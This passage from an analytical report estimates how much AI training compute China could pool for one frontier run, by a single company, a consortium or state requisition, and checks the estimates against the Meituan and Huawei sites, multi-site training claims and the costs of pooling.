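| One company (H100e) | 5,000 | 40,000 | 210,000 |
| Operations | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| Consortium (H100e) | 3,000 | 50,000 | 410,000 |
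| Operations | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| State requisition (H100e) | 12,000 | 135,000 | 730,000 |
| Operations | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 |

The low and high columns are more extreme than the ends of a 90% interval, because every fraction would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either one. In the low case, a consortium gets fewer chips than a single company, so nobody would form a consortium.

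### Checking the result against real runs and sites

The low figure for one company is too low if Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 domestic accelerators, which would be about 17,000 H100e if they were 910Bs.

Cunningham estimates the size of the run from what Meituan has published about the model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A standard approximation for training compute multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six:

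6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = about 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days, assuming 30% utilisation and an allowance for lost time. The chips therefore averaged roughly a fifth of their rated speed. Over 90 days the same cluster could do about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Meituan also had to design the model and the cluster around the chips' weaknesses. It split the work in six ways and grouped up to 48 machines into "superpods" with fast internal links, which it says raised training speed by about 30%. Nobody outside the company has verified its account.

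Huawei's Horinger campus suggests that a company could do a much larger training run than Meituan's. Epoch AI estimates the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100e for August 2026, from about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The middle result for one company equals half of this capacity. Using the whole campus for one run would mean stopping every other job there. At Ascend efficiency, it would provide 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, about the scale of Claude Opus 4.

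The state could take over the same campus, so the low figure of 12,000 for the state is also hard to believe. About 17,000 H100e for one company and 80,000 for the state seem better lower limits, although the state figure depends on Epoch AI's estimate of how full Horinger's racks are. The high figure for one company, 210,000, is more than any known mainland site contains, so reaching it would require linking at least two of the largest sites.

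These limits apply only to the mainland. A 90-day training run on half of ByteDance's cluster in Johor could reach 0.7 to 1.0 × 10^27 operations if the forecast of the cluster's size is right. That is more than the state could manage on the mainland in the middle case. The largest Chinese training run may therefore depend more on access to foreign data centres than on the mainland stock.

### Training across several sites

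Linking sites would make a pool much more useful because owners wouldn't have to move their chips. Each site usually gets a copy of the model and part of the training data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they calculated so that the copies stay identical.

The most ambitious Chinese claim about combining data centres is that computing power pooled over the Future Network Test Facility, an optical network that connects 40 cities over about 2,000 kilometres, achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a data-centre contractor, relays this figure from Chinese media reports.

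The project's director, Liu Yunjie, said that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters typically takes over 500,000 steps, and that each takes about 16 seconds on the network. He said each step would take more than 20 seconds longer without the network. At 16 seconds each, 500,000 steps take about 93 days, so the network would be fast enough for a practical run.

But the account doesn't give the number of chips or how the project measured efficiency. The one data transfer it describes would also be too slow for this kind of training. The network sent 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in about 1.6 hours, or roughly 100 gigabits per second. For a model with 200 billion parameters, the changes from one training step take up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them at that speed would take 32 seconds, twice the claimed length of a whole step.

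The claim could still be true, because the training links may be faster than the telescope's. The sites could also compress the changes or exchange them less often, though that may make the model worse. Distance itself is a small problem, since a signal crosses 2,000 kilometres of fibre in about a hundredth of a second.

Until someone publicly reports a large training run across several sites in China, it seems safer to treat such runs as possible but unproven. The middle case for the state, 135,000 H100e, would need little linking between sites because it is only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Ulanqab. The high case, 730,000 H100e, would need many linked sites.

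### Whether pooling could make up for a smaller stock

A country with fewer chips can still train a leading model if it puts enough of them into one run. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take about 6% of the mainland stock, or about 12% if the stock were half as large. By this measure, a limit on China's total compute does little to prevent one very large run.

ChinaTalk argues against this with two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e. One has about 300,000 of the newest chips in a few well-connected data centres. The other has only 50,000, scattered over several clusters, plus millions of weaker chips. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first can train the next generation of models. To keep up, Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American lab does, which is difficult while they compete so hard with one another.

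The point about competition is strong, but the imaginary country is a poor match for China. About a third of the mainland stock is H800s, H200s and smuggled Nvidia chips, and Meituan's run suggests that even older Huawei chips can train a large model. A shortage of suitable chips is therefore a less serious obstacle than the spread of chips across many owners and sites.

Huawei's distribution of its chips supports the point about competition. According to the leaked and unconfirmed account of DeepSeek's investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted 200,000 Ascends and got about 16,000, or 8%. That is slightly more than 1% of Huawei's likely output for 2026. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 chips would fill about 42 CloudMatrix systems, which is far too few for a leading training run.

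If the full 200,000 chips were Ascend 950s, they would have equaled about 100,000 H100e and could have done 0.9 to 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, about 12 times as many as the 16,000. If the account is accurate, Huawei spread its chips among many customers even though one of China's strongest developers wanted far more.

The case for pooling also depends on which American model China is trying to match. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations would take about 15% of the mainland stock. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had grown at that pace since Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 operations by the end of 2026. A run of that size would take 1.8 million H100e, more than all the suitable Nvidia chips in mainland China. By pooling chips, China could therefore plausibly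 repeat the largest American run of 2025, but perhaps not that of 2026.

A developer may not need to match its rivals' compute to produce a competitive model. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. Distillation helps a follower more than a developer trying to take the lead.

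### What a pooled run would cost

Requisition would probably disrupt services unless the state took only chips that were already free. If the state raised the free share of suitable chips from half to three-quarters, the middle estimate for one run would rise from 135,000 to about 200,000 H100e, enough for a run the size of Grok 4 on Nvidia chips. But owners across the country would have to take another 225,000 H100e away from users, about a quarter of the serving capacity in Corvino's doubled estimate.

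Renting 225,000 H100e for 90 days would cost about $1 billion at September's H100 rental price. The state could easily pay that, but would find it harder to compensate companies whose customers left for a competitor.

The final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's research and development compute. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on that compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers, over roughly the following year.

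At those shares, the whole programme would use between four and ten times as many chip-hours as a 90-day final run. If all of it had to run on the state's pool, the owners would lose their chips for between 13 months and two and a half years. A 90-day requisition would be enough only if the developer had already finished its experiments.

Developers can reduce this burden by running many of their experiments on chips that are unsuitable for the final run, because experiments don't need one huge cluster. A follower can also learn from what the leaders publish. MiniMax's high share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support a whole programme on the scale of Kimi K3. He estimates that K3's final run took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

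Moving chips to one site would avoid having to link sites, but it would take time. Epoch AI assumes that fitting servers into a finished building at Horinger takes three months, and finds that buildings there take about two years from the start of the shell to full operation. A pool of 100,000 H100e in 910Cs would need about 185 megawatts, more than Horinger had in August 2026. Z.ai's 1-gigawatt site might have room, since only part of it was operating in July. Even a three-month delay matters, because the largest American run grows by about 50% in that time if the fivefold trend continues.

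Sending new chips to one developer would be simpler for the government than taking installed ones from many. Huawei's output of 910Cs and 950DTs in 2026 averages about 100,000 H100e a quarter, so two quarters of deliveries to a single site would exceed the middle estimate for the state. Huawei's other customers would have to wait for new chips, but they would keep the ones they already had.

There seems to be no published Chinese rule for requisitioning private accelerators, but Beijing plans to build more data centres of its own. Enki AI's *China AI Data Center Expansion* cites a Reuters report of a five-year, $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres with at least 80% domestic hardware. If much of that network used one kind of Ascend chip at a few large sites, the state could organise a leading training run without requisitioning anything. If the state spread the money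 over many cities and chipmakers, it would have more chips but would still find them hard to use together.
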